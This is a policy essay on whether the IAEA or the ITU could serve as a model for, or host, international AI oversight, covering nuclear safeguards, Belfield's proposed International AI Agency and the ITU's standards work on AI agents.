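A government has to agree before the IAEA can inspect. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most states have agreed in advance, for all their peaceful nuclear material. On 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises volunteer selected sites. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on specific items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

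If a government invited the IAEA to inspect a data centre where a company trains frontier AI, the agency would have consent to enter. But training a chatbot is not an activity in the field of atomic energy, and under the principle of speciality one member cannot widen the agency's mandate by inviting it in. A model built to design reactor cores would be a closer case, since reactor design belongs to that field. However, safeguards exist to detect military use of nuclear technology, so the IAEA would still have no basis for testing whether the model could help a hacker.

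Article XX defines the nuclear materials that the Statute covers and lets the Board of Governors, the IAEA's 35-member executive, add "such other material" as it decides. Declaring AI chips to be nuclear source material would fit the literal wording but would be very unlikely to survive a challenge, because the rest of the definition concerns uranium and thorium and the objectives in Article II would still apply. Under the standard safeguards agreement, an addition also binds a state only once that state accepts it.

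In practice the IAEA has left even the nuclear materials neptunium and americium outside the definitions, though both might be usable in a nuclear explosive. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the agency tracks separated quantities of them through a special scheme with the relevant states.

The IAEA's other regulatory task is to set safety standards. These apply to its own operations and to projects it assists, and to other nuclear activities only at a state's request. In setting them, Article III.A.6 obliges the IAEA to consult the UN organs and specialised agencies concerned, and to collaborate with them where appropriate. It would therefore have to consult a new AI agency about, say, a safety standard for AI in reactor control rooms if states made the new body a specialised agency. The duty does not cover related organisations, such as the IAEA itself. An AI agency with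 that status would need an agreement with the IAEA under Article XVI, which allows one with any organisation that does related work.

Under Article XII, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it at once and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for materials back, and the agency can suspend the state's membership rights. The IAEA can withdraw its own help, but only the Security Council can oblige all UN members to impose sanctions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) slightly overstates this limit when it describes the IAEA as having no authority to act directly.

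### How safeguards work

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

Take a hypothetical state that stores 100 kilograms of plutonium in 50 containers of two kilograms each. That is twelve and a half significant quantities. The IAEA would proceed roughly like this:

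1. The state declares the plutonium. It sends the IAEA the design of the store and a report on its contents, and inspectors visit to compare the building with the drawings.
2. Inspectors check the accounts. The IAEA likens this to auditing a bank: they compare the store's books with the state's report, then verify that the plutonium is really there.
3. They fit seals, cameras and detectors, so that nobody can open a container unnoticed between visits. Almost 300 of the agency's systems around the world run unattended, and some transmit data to its headquarters in Vienna.
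4. They come back to count, weigh and measure. They may send small samples to a laboratory, or take environmental samples to look for traces of material that the state never declared.
5. The agency evaluates everything it knows about the state and draws a conclusion.

A state that wanted one significant quantity would have to remove four containers, and it might put dummies in their place. Inspectors can have a good chance of noticing without measuring all 50 containers. If they pick *n* at random, the chance that they miss all four dummies is C(50 − *n*, 4) ÷ C(50, 4), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Eight measurements give them a 51 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy, and 22 give 91 per cent.

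Inspectors also have to notice missing material in time. The IAEA estimates that a state with every other part and facility ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, and pure plutonium oxide in one to three weeks. A yearly count alone would come far too late, which is why seals and cameras matter so much.

For uranium, only the uranium-235 counts toward a significant quantity. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* (2026) reports that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the American strikes of June 2025. This contained 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten and a half significant quantities.

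The choice of figure greatly affects the budget. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same. He describes the agency as chronically underfunded and says any change to the values is politically charged. An AI agency would face the same pressure, because every threshold it set would determine how many inspectors it needed.

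In the early 1990s the IAEA discovered nuclear activities that some states under full safeguards had never declared. Its inspectors had concentrated on declared sites. In 1993 it drew up two groups of reforms: those it could carry out under its existing authority, and those that required states to grant it more authority. The second group led to the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement under which states give the agency more information and wider access.

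Where a state has accepted the protocol, the IAEA can try to reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It had done so for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to an EU statement to the Board on the safeguards results for 2025. Even in its own field, the IAEA had to ask for more powers before it could search properly for hidden sites. An AI inspectorate would need such powers from the start, since a developer would be unlikely to hide anything in a data centre it had declared.

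### Which steps would work for AI

Nuclear accounting works because nuclear material cannot be copied. If someone removes four containers from a store, a count will show that four are missing. Inspectors could count AI chips in much the same way as they count fuel rods, but this method does not work for model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so checking the original will not reveal the theft.

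| Safeguards step | Chips and data centres | Training runs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Owners register chips and large sites | Developers give notice before they start | Developers can list their models, but nobody can prove the list complete |
| Accounting | Inspectors compare serial numbers with sales records | Auditors compare declared runs with chip use | No counterpart, because copying removes nothing |
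| Seals and cameras | Tamper-evident parts and location checks | Remote checks show whether a chip is busy | Secure storage protects known copies only |
| Inspection | Inspectors examine randomly chosen racks | Inspectors examine logs and interview staff | Testers measure what a declared model can do |
| Traces of hidden activity | Power use, heat and purchases give weak clues | The same weak clues, while the run lasts | Almost none |
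| Conclusion | Feasible for declared sites, harder for a whole country | Only as reliable as the count of chips | Nobody can conclude that no other copy exists |

A training run is an activity, so inspectors cannot count it as they count chips, but they could infer it from how chips are used because it occupies a great many of them for a long time. Regulators have tried to define which runs matter by the amount of computation. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold, about five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

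A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working for 90 days. This assumes that each H100, a chip from 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in training, and that a developer achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. Inspectors could hardly overlook that many chips in one building, but they might overlook 32 buildings with 1,000 each if developers learned to train efficiently across many sites.

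This threshold would become outdated much faster than the nuclear one. The IAEA's values for uranium go back to its first safeguards glossary, in 1980. Belfield expects the AI threshold to rise over time, so that it covers only the few largest training runs. But training also becomes more efficient, so an agency that raised its threshold to spare smaller companies could exempt models more dangerous than those it had inspected a few years before.

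Undeclared AI work is also harder to detect than undeclared nuclear work. Processing plutonium in secret may leave traces that a laboratory can identify, but computing leaves none. A hidden data centre would need electricity, cooling and chips, but ordinary data centres need them too, so inspectors could not identify it by those needs alone.

The IAEA can end safeguards on nuclear material once it determines that the material has been consumed, diluted until it is useless, or made practicably irrecoverable. An AI agency could similarly stop monitoring chips after watching a company shred them, but it could not do this for model weights, because watching a company delete one copy would not prove that no others exist.

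### Widening the IAEA's mandate

The members could amend the Statute to include AI, and Article XVIII allows any of them to propose the change. The Director General must send the text to all members at least 90 days before the General Conference considers it, and the Board may comment. Two-thirds of the members present and voting must approve the amendment, and then two-thirds of all members must accept it through their own constitutional procedures. The IAEA had 178 members in 2024, so 119 would have had to accept. The amendment would then bind all members, although a member that refused to accept it could leave the agency.

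According to the French edition of the IAEA Statute, amendments took effect in 1963, 1973 and 1989. All of them changed Article VI, on the Board's membership, and none extended the agency's work to a new subject. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board, but 25 years later too few members had accepted it for it to take effect. An amendment to cover AI would be unlikely to take effect any faster.

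Even if the IAEA gained a mandate to inspect AI, its Statute would still reserve 13 of the Board's 35 seats for members with advanced nuclear technology. Singapore, which has pressed for AI rules but has no nuclear power station, would have to compete for one of the elected seats. Existing safeguards agreements also cover only nuclear material, so the IAEA could not inspect AI in any country until that country's government signed a new agreement.

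The argument for giving the IAEA oversight of AI is that it already has much of what a new agency would have to build. It has trained inspectors, a route to the Security Council and staff whom the Statute forbids to disclose industrial secrets. But its inspectors are trained in nuclear work, so it would have to hire AI engineers, just as a new agency would. Their salaries would compete with nuclear inspections for a tight budget. The greatest danger is that a dispute over AI could damage nuclear safeguards. A government that objected to inspections of its data centres could threaten to leave the IAEA, and the other members would have to weigh AI oversight against the agency's nuclear work. That risk seems to me to outweigh what the IAEA could add.

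### The IAEA's own work on AI

The IAEA can also deal with AI wherever it touches nuclear matters, without an amendment. It held a conference on AI and nuclear energy in Vienna in December 2025. In June 2026 Russia's representative, Mikhail Ulyanov, told the Board that the agency's work on AI was still expanding. He asked the secretariat to consider a technical working group on AI in nuclear power to organize that work better, according to Prime's *Ульянов призвал МАГАТЭ создать рабочую группу по ИИ в атомной энергетике* (2026). Russia has a commercial interest in this work. The head of Rosatom, its state nuclear company, said during the Vienna conference that AI could do much to reduce the cost of nuclear projects.

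AI falls most clearly within the IAEA's remit when it is used in reactors. If an operator let an AI system adjust a reactor's cooling, the IAEA could write a safety standard for that system under Article III.A.6, just as it could for a pump. The agency may also use AI in its safeguards work, for example to sort camera footage, since it may choose its own tools. It would still need human inspectors to confirm an alarm, because a government could easily dismiss an accusation based on software nobody could explain.

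When a data centre runs on nuclear power, the IAEA's mandate covers only the power plant. Belfield's paper includes a picture of a nuclear-powered 960-megawatt Amazon data centre campus and comments that both the data centre and the power plant can be detected and monitored. IAEA inspectors could account for the fuel in such a reactor if the government had put the reactor under safeguards, but they would have no right to ask what the data centre's chips were computing.

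The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, has shown little desire to go further. In July 2026 he told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). He doubted that anyone could put developments in Russia, China and the United States "in one sack" and claim to govern them. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria, and wanted to work with the leading companies, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, to obtain minimum guarantees. RIA Novosti reported the next day that he wanted humans to keep the final decision as AI develops.

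The news agency reported in its headline that Grossi opposed global control of AI, which is stronger than the words it quoted. Common criteria and minimum guarantees are close to what a modest standards agency would produce. As a candidate for UN Secretary-General, Grossi needed to avoid a veto, so he had reason not to propose an inspectorate that Russia, China or the United States might oppose. Still, a Director General who wanted the IAEA to take on AI would probably have put it differently.

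### Belfield's International AI Agency

If the IAEA stays within its field, states that want AI inspections will need another body. Works cited in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) suggest that researchers were discussing the IAEA as a model for one by 2019. The idea reached a wider public in 2023, when the Pope, Guterres, and Sam Altman and two of his OpenAI colleagues all supported it. Belfield concedes that nobody offered a substantive plan at the time, and critics soon attacked the comparison. Hatz reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discussed an "IAEA for AI" also stressed its limits, and many researchers preferred to combine features of several institutions.

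Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, tried to supply the missing plan by proposing an International AI Agency with three tasks taken from the IAEA: developing safeguards standards, monitoring and inspecting, and promoting research and access to AI. The third gives countries without frontier AI a reason to join. The agency would monitor individual companies and data centres, whereas a rival design would certify whole states.

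He would build it in five phases. National AI safety institutes would first test new frontier models, then set up ways to share data and methods. Governments would use the AI summits to turn common practice into agreed safeguards. Monitoring would start with simple checks, such as whether a company had published the safety policy it promised, and move on to checking chips remotely without revealing what they are computing. Inspectors would visit the largest data centres only in the last phase. To protect trade secrets, they might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment.

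Random checks of that kind could work at a very large site. If a company had tampered with one chip in a hundred, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one tampered chip. They would be much less likely to catch a company that had tampered with only a handful.

To make states comply, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not meet the agency's safeguards. He argues that this leverage would last, because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state could not rely on a stockpile. The agreement would also affect little ordinary trade, since he estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 chips are of this kind.

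The plan's weakness is its membership, since Belfield thinks an agency of the United States and its allies, without China, is the likelier outcome. Such an agency could reassure its members about one another, but not about Chinese developers, whom many of them worry about most. Belfield acknowledges that the chip agreement could antagonise China, encourage smuggling and look unfair to the states it disadvantages. The plan also depends on American leadership, which is doubtful because the White House objects to global governance of AI. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that Belfield cites as part of the American foundation for the plan.

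### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Belfield answers three criticisms of the analogy, some more convincingly than others. One is that inspectors can find uranium but not software. He agrees that they cannot find a finished model, but argues that they can detect the process of making one. If computing trends continue, he writes, a frontier training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. The necessary equipment also comes from few companies, with one to three manufacturers at many steps in the chip supply chain, compared with six to 59 for each of the nuclear goods under export controls.

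This reply works for the largest training runs but is much weaker once a model has been trained, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. Hatz notes that a release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Belfield admits that his plans would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training across scattered sites made huge data centres unnecessary.

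Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy went further in October 2026, saying that a comprehensive ban on AI would be technically almost impossible to verify, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Such a ban would be far harder to check than a duty to declare the largest training runs.

Critics also argue that states agreed about the nuclear danger after Hiroshima but do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that the main governments already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that tests of new models will supply the missing evidence. The speeches of September 2026 confirmed that he is right about governments' worry. But the critics overstate how much the nuclear consensus helped. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of dangerous nuclear activities.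 According to research that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. The NPT became possible only later, once both superpowers were vulnerable and gained from stopping the spread of weapons.

Agreement about the danger was therefore not enough in the nuclear case, and it probably won't be enough for AI. Tests can show the United States and China that a model is dangerous, but not that each would gain from accepting limits. Belfield's claim that an agency could start small is better supported. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it had no model agreement for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s. But such a gradual start is also a serious risk for AI, because thirteen years is a long time in a field where a new generation of models arrives every year or two.

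Belfield disputes the claim that the IAEA has failed, saying that most assessments judge it remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards and monitoring compliance. That was a fair reply in 2024, though Iran's history up to then supported both views. An exiled opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed the country's secret nuclear programme in 2002, but inspectors then confirmed violations and the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council. UN sanctions and years of negotiation led to the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited the programme and gave inspectors extensive access. The United States left the deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied, as Wasil and colleagues recount.

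Since then the agency has become unable to monitor much of the programme. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and fighting resumed in February 2026. That month Iran told the IAEA (2026) that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, says the agency stopped verification under its safeguards agreement with Iran after 28 February. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026) reported that by June the agency could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium. In mid-September Grossi said that inspectors had made only one visit in more than six months, to the Bushehr power station, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı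 uyarıda bulundu*.

This seriously weakens the case for the model, but it does not show that inspections are useless. The IAEA had measured Iran's stock before the attacks, so other governments at least know how much uranium inspectors can no longer verify. But the agency had no way to regain access. An AI agency in the same position would be worse off, because ten significant quantities of uranium have to be physically hidden and guarded, while a developer could copy a model's weights to another country before the inspectors had left.

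Enforcement against the leading AI powers would be even harder because the United States and China, unlike Iran, have vetoes in the Security Council. A new agency could report either of them to the Council under a clause copied from Article XII, but either could block the response. Belfield's chip agreement avoids the veto because exporters can withhold chips without a vote. It would put pressure on states that import advanced chips, but very little on the United States, whose companies design most of them.

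## What the ITU does on AI, and how standard-setting could be shared

Several international organisations already set standards for AI, but the same is not true of inspecting it. The ITU, which Singapore's foreign minister cited as one model for a new body, had more than 470 AI standards and related publications finished or in preparation by March 2026, according to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). Most of the work the report describes concerns networks, video and devices. The ITU's mandate explains why little of it deals with the dangers that prompted the Norwegian-Finnish call.

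### What its members have empowered the ITU to do

European states founded the ITU in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks. It now has 194 member states, and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations take part in its work. Article 1 of its Constitution lists its purposes, including allocating radio frequencies, preventing interference between radio stations and helping the world agree on telecommunication standards. An annex defines telecommunication as sending or receiving signs, signals, images, sounds or "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio or similar means. "Intelligence" here is an old word for information, so the phrase does not bring artificial intelligence into the mandate.

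Article 1 would easily cover a rule on how two AI agents identify themselves to each other over the internet, because that concerns communication, but it would not cover a test of whether a chatbot can help someone grow a pathogen, even if the user reached the chatbot by phone.

In practice, the ITU's members have stretched its mandate. The ITU has expanded into information technology since 1998 and done more work on the internet, according to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). The Internet Society, a non-profit that wants engineers, companies and civil society to keep their part in running the internet, opposes a larger role for the ITU. Its paper describes a continuing dispute among member states over how large that role should be.

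The ITU has three sectors. The radiocommunication sector manages radio frequencies and satellite orbits, the standardisation sector writes technical standards, and the development sector helps poorer countries build and use networks. The Plenipotentiary Conference sits above all three. Member states meet there every four years to elect the leadership, set the budget and adopt resolutions that direct the staff. The conference can also amend the Constitution if two-thirds of the accredited delegations agree, but an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

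### Binding regulations and voluntary Recommendations

The ITU's Radio Regulations are a treaty that member states revise at a world conference every three to four years. A government that wants to license a communications satellite tells the ITU which frequencies and orbit it will use, negotiates with countries whose systems might suffer interference, and applies for an entry in an international register. The entry gives the satellite a claim to protection against interference from later systems, so governments have a reason to follow the rules even though the ITU cannot fine anyone.

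Enforcement is weak when a government does not care about the benefit. A country that suffers interference complains to the country causing it and may ask the ITU for help. An elected Radio Regulations Board can consider the case but cannot switch off a transmitter. In June 2026 EU ministers expressed concern about interference with satellite navigation, which endangers aircraft and ships. Their negotiating position, the Council of the European Union's *ITU's plenipotentiærkonference 2026 (den 9.-27. november 2026 i Doha)* (2026, in Danish), supports giving the ITU more capacity to advise and assist states but does not call for sanctions.

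The ITU's technical standards, which it calls Recommendations, are voluntary. A phone maker can ignore one, but its phones may then not work with other companies' equipment. A Recommendation becomes binding when a law or treaty refers to it. The Radio Regulations incorporate some Recommendations this way. Each reference specifies a version, so a newer version is not binding until a conference updates the reference.

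The ITU approved Recommendation Y.3172 through its usual process. The recommendation describes a common architecture for building machine learning into 5G and later networks, so that an operator can combine components from different suppliers.

1. In November 2017 Study Group 13, the ITU's expert group on future networks, set up a focus group on machine learning. Focus groups are open to experts from outside the membership, but they cannot approve standards.
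2. The focus group drafted an architecture and passed it to Study Group 13, whose members turned it into a draft Recommendation.
3. The study group gave its "consent", which means that it judged the text mature enough for the approval procedure.
4. The ITU put the text out for comment. Under this procedure, a draft passes after four weeks if nobody raises a point of substance. If someone does, the experts revise it and hold a further review, or send it back to the study group.
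5. The ITU approved the Recommendation in June 2019, about nineteen months after the focus group began.

Texts with implications for policy or regulation go through a slower procedure. The ITU consults governments first, and a single government can block the text by opposing it at the decisive meeting. A Recommendation on who is answerable for an AI agent's actions would probably have to go through this procedure, while one on machine learning inside a phone network can avoid it.

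### The ITU's AI programme

In 2022 the Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest adopted Resolution 214, on AI technologies and telecommunications. The drafts behind it included Canada and the United States' *Draft New Resolution [CAN/USA-1]* (2022) and one from European governments. USCIB, a US business association, listed AI among the conference subjects that mattered most to its members. The resolution directs the ITU's own work and puts no duties on AI developers. The *International Telecommunication Union's Contribution to the priority theme* describes the ITU's whole AI programme as guided by the resolution.

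The best-known part of that programme is AI for Good, which the ITU has run since 2017, now with the support of more than 50 UN partners. It holds a yearly summit in Geneva, along with start-up competitions, training and almost daily online talks. In July 2026 the summit and a related forum drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026). This experience would help a new agency that wanted worldwide participation. But the summit mainly promotes helpful uses of AI, and the agency would need different staff and procedures to convene governments within hours if a model became dangerous.

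The ITU's AI programme has grown so much that in 2025 its staff had to take an inventory. They counted more than 100 activities and considered which to expand, keep or end. One is a framework for assessing AI readiness, so the ITU, UNESCO and UNDP could now all question the same ministry about its readiness.

The ITU's newest work comes closer to AI safety. On 9 July 2026, the ITU announced a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a person's behalf (ITU, 2026). Agents might impersonate people or take unauthorised actions across connected systems, so the group is to develop ways to keep humans in control of tasks such as making payments and running critical infrastructure. It plans to produce outputs including definitions, technical architectures, and security benchmarks for assessing agents continuously. It reports to Study Group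 17, which writes the ITU's security standards. Constantin explained in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026) that a focus group gathers experts before any formal standard exists. The group scheduled its first meeting for November 2026 in Paris and its second for January 2027.

The ITU itself divides responsibility for AI agents among its study groups. Study Group 17 works on their identity and security, and Study Group 13 on how they communicate and collaborate. Either group could be responsible for a standard for identifying agents on networks.

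### The 2026 conference in Doha

Member states met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026 to decide the ITU's direction for the next four years. Nobody expected them to amend the Constitution. In March, the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) argued for leaving it unchanged because members could redirect the organisation more efficiently by other means. The argument over AI was therefore about Resolution 214, which six proposals sought to revise.

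The United States wanted the narrowest mandate. The ITU listed its proposal on 25 October, two weeks before the conference opened. According to Anthony Rutkowski, who criticized the proposal in the CircleID opinion article *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, it would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and removed references to shared concerns. It would also have banned ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. If read strictly, this ban would have threatened the new focus group, which invites specialists in law and regulation, and the ITU's role in leading the UN's working group on AI with UNESCO.

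Rutkowski called the other five proposals modest. They came from the African states, the Arab states, Australia, the European regional group CEPT, and jointly from China, India and Viet Nam. EU ministers supported the ITU's work on AI within its mandate, and praised the AI for Good summits as an example, but wanted the ITU to avoid overlap with other organisations. The Internet Society, which may attend but not vote, likewise accepted AI studies that stayed within the ITU's technical field and did not duplicate work elsewhere.

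Some developing countries had been pushing the other way. Egypt proposed a resolution on AI at a 2025 ITU development conference in Baku and led the negotiations over it, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. The resolution directs the ITU's development sector to provide technical assistance and training, especially to developing countries. It gives the ITU more work on AI but no new authority over the companies that build it.

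Under the AI priority agreed in Doha, the ITU is to promote secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards and good practices for more efficient and resilient communications technology, and help developing countries build skills (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). This continues the ITU's existing work. None of it involves inspecting developers or deciding when a model has become too dangerous.

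It is still unclear how much of the American proposal survived. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts, but only authorised users could open the provisional text, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The published priorities refer to "AI", not "super intelligence", so the proposed change of name apparently failed. They also omit governance, regulation and ethics, which may be a concession to Washington or may only reflect how short the press release was.

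The conference also adopted the ITU's first resolution on lunar exploration, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026). A resolution was enough to extend the ITU's work to lunar exploration because lunar missions need radio frequencies, which the ITU's Constitution already covers. A resolution on testing frontier models for dangerous abilities would have no such connection to what the Constitution covers.

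Money may limit the ITU's AI work as much as law does. Its secretariat asked for extra AI funding in spring 2026, while the EU wanted no increase, even for inflation, in the unit used to calculate members' contributions.

### The overlap with ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also write international AI standards, through a joint subcommittee called JTC 1/SC 42. Both are private bodies whose members are national standards organisations and committees. The subcommittee gives each national delegation an equal vote. It has published standards and reports on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks.

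One SC 42 standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assesses risks and assigns responsibility. Independent auditors, rather than ISO or IEC, certify companies against it. A certificate means that the auditors found a working management system, but not that the company's models are safe.

The ITU's work already overlaps with SC 42's. The ITU's focus group plans to agree on terminology, but SC 42 published a terminology standard in 2022 that defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. This definition is broad enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner. The ITU's experts may well need a narrower term for software that spends people's money, but if they also call it an "agent", a company that follows both standards will have two definitions of the same word.

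The ITU, ISO and IEC coordinate through a partnership called the World Standards Cooperation. They sometimes write standards together, as their experts did for JPEG AI, an image format that uses machine learning. A shared database lists over 800 AI standards and technical publications from the three bodies and IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards. The three also started a yearly AI standards summit, which adopted a joint statement in Seoul in December 2025. These arrangements help experts notice duplication, but none of the three can order another to stop. When two committees want to cover the same subject, they have to agree to share it or each write their own text.

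Some researchers would prefer that ISO and IEC write AI safety standards. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argues that the ITU's place in the UN system makes its work more political. Fort also cites criticism that the ITU's lax procedures have let through poor or politically motivated proposals and led some major US companies to leave. Voluntary standards depend on companies choosing to adopt them. If the leading American developers stay away, the ITU could approve a standard for AI agents that most of the world's agents don't follow.

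But Fort also finds serious faults in SC 42. It works slowly, usually revises a standard only every five years, and takes up subjects that its members propose in response to market demand. Most of its standards are behind a paywall, whereas the ITU publishes nearly all its Recommendations for free. Fort therefore wants national AI safety institutes to contribute their technical knowledge to standard-setting, both through SC 42 and in smaller groups of countries.

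### A standard for identifying AI agents

Suppose an AI agent working for a Kenyan travel company buys tickets from a Brazilian airline. The airline needs to know whom the agent represents and how much it may spend. The ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, pointed out in a speech that agents have no phone numbers, passports or ID numbers. A standard could require the agent to present a digital credential that names the company, states a spending limit and lets the airline check that the credential has not been revoked.

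The ITU can write this standard. The subject fits its mandate, and Study Group 17 has already started on identity management for agents. If the work took as long as Y.3172 did, the ITU would approve a Recommendation in about February 2028. It might take longer, because governments could ask for the slower procedure by arguing that identity rules affect privacy and law enforcement. Internet engineers would also have a claim to the work. Many of them write protocols in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which anyone may join, and the Internet Society thinks the IETF and similar bodies are the best place to develop those protocols.

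The ITU mostly cannot make the standard mandatory. Kenya and Brazil could each require the credential by law, and the EU could refer to the standard in its own rules. In principle, the ITU's members could also write it into the International Telecommunication Regulations, which are a binding treaty like the Radio Regulations. But when they last revised that treaty, in 2012, only 89 of the 144 states entitled to sign did so at the conference, largely because of a dispute over the internet. When the EU prepared for Doha, it opposed any new conference to revise the treaty. An AI treaty that created a new agency would be a more plausible route, since it could incorporate the ITU's text as the Radio Regulations incorporate Recommendations.

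A laboratory can easily check whether an agent's credential is genuine, whether the agent refuses to exceed its limit in trial purchases, and whether cancellation takes effect. The ITU can write such tests, and it already keeps a voluntary database of products that have passed tests against its Recommendations. But the focus group also wants to assess whether an agent's behaviour is trustworthy, which is very hard to test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that the British AI safety institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. One reason is that small changes in a test's wording can greatly change a model's results. An airline could therefore trust a certificate about who sent an agent much more than one about how the agent will behave.

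If the travel company gave its agent a false credential in another firm's name, the ITU could not examine the company's servers, because it has no inspectorate for AI systems. It also has no power to cancel the credential or impose a fine. Kenyan police or regulators could act under national law, but if the company were in a country that refused to help, the airline could do little except block the agent.

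The history of web certificates suggests that private companies might fill this gap. A browser checks that it has reached a bank's real website by using a certificate. The certificate's format comes from X.509, a 1988 ITU Recommendation that ISO and IEC also publish. Many organisations issue certificates, and browser makers decide which issuers to trust. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, without any involvement from the ITU, and the company was bankrupt within weeks.

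This was faster than any international inspection would have been. Large AI platforms could likewise shut out agents whose credentials came from a careless issuer. But then a few companies, most of them American, would decide which agents could do business worldwide, and they would have no duty to hear an appeal from Kenya. A new agency could set rules for these decisions and hear the appeals.

| Task | What the ITU can do | Who else can do it now | What a new agency could add |
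|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Draft and approve a Recommendation | ISO and IEC, the IETF | Little, and it would duplicate their work |
| Making it an obligation | Very little without a treaty revision that many members oppose | National parliaments, the EU | A treaty that makes the existing text binding on its members |
| Testing systems against it | Write test methods and list products that pass | Private laboratories, AI safety institutes | Checks on the laboratories, so that countries accept each other's results |
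| Acting on a breach | Give advice | National regulators, large platforms | Warnings to all members, appeals, and pressure on states that shelter offenders |

### Whether a new agency should write its own standards

The signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish call want an institution to "set standards", which could mean drafting new texts or choosing existing ones and making them binding. Drafting a new text for the agent credential would be wasteful, because the agency would have to recruit the same engineers, often from the same companies, and developers would wait to see which text prevailed before building anything. The ITU and ISO also include the United States and China, while a new agency might start without either. Fort thinks standards for connecting systems benefit most from wide participation, since their value depends on how many people use them.

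For frontier safety, Fort suggests that a smaller group of like-minded governments should set the thresholds, because a threshold reflects how much risk a society will accept. Engineers can measure how much a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, but they have no special authority to decide how much help is acceptable. There is also little market demand for a standard on when a company should stop training, so SC 42 may never receive a proposal for one. The ITU would have trouble justifying such a standard under Article 1, and the United States would probably object.

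Existing bodies may also be too slow to set thresholds. The proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would start regulating models at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Heim and Koessler, whom they cite, argue for revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months. SC 42 usually works on a five-year cycle, so a threshold could miss up to about 30 of those revisions. The ITU and ISO are also set up to publish their standards, but some tests have to stay secret. A published list of questions about making pathogens would help people who want to make them and let developers train their models to pass.

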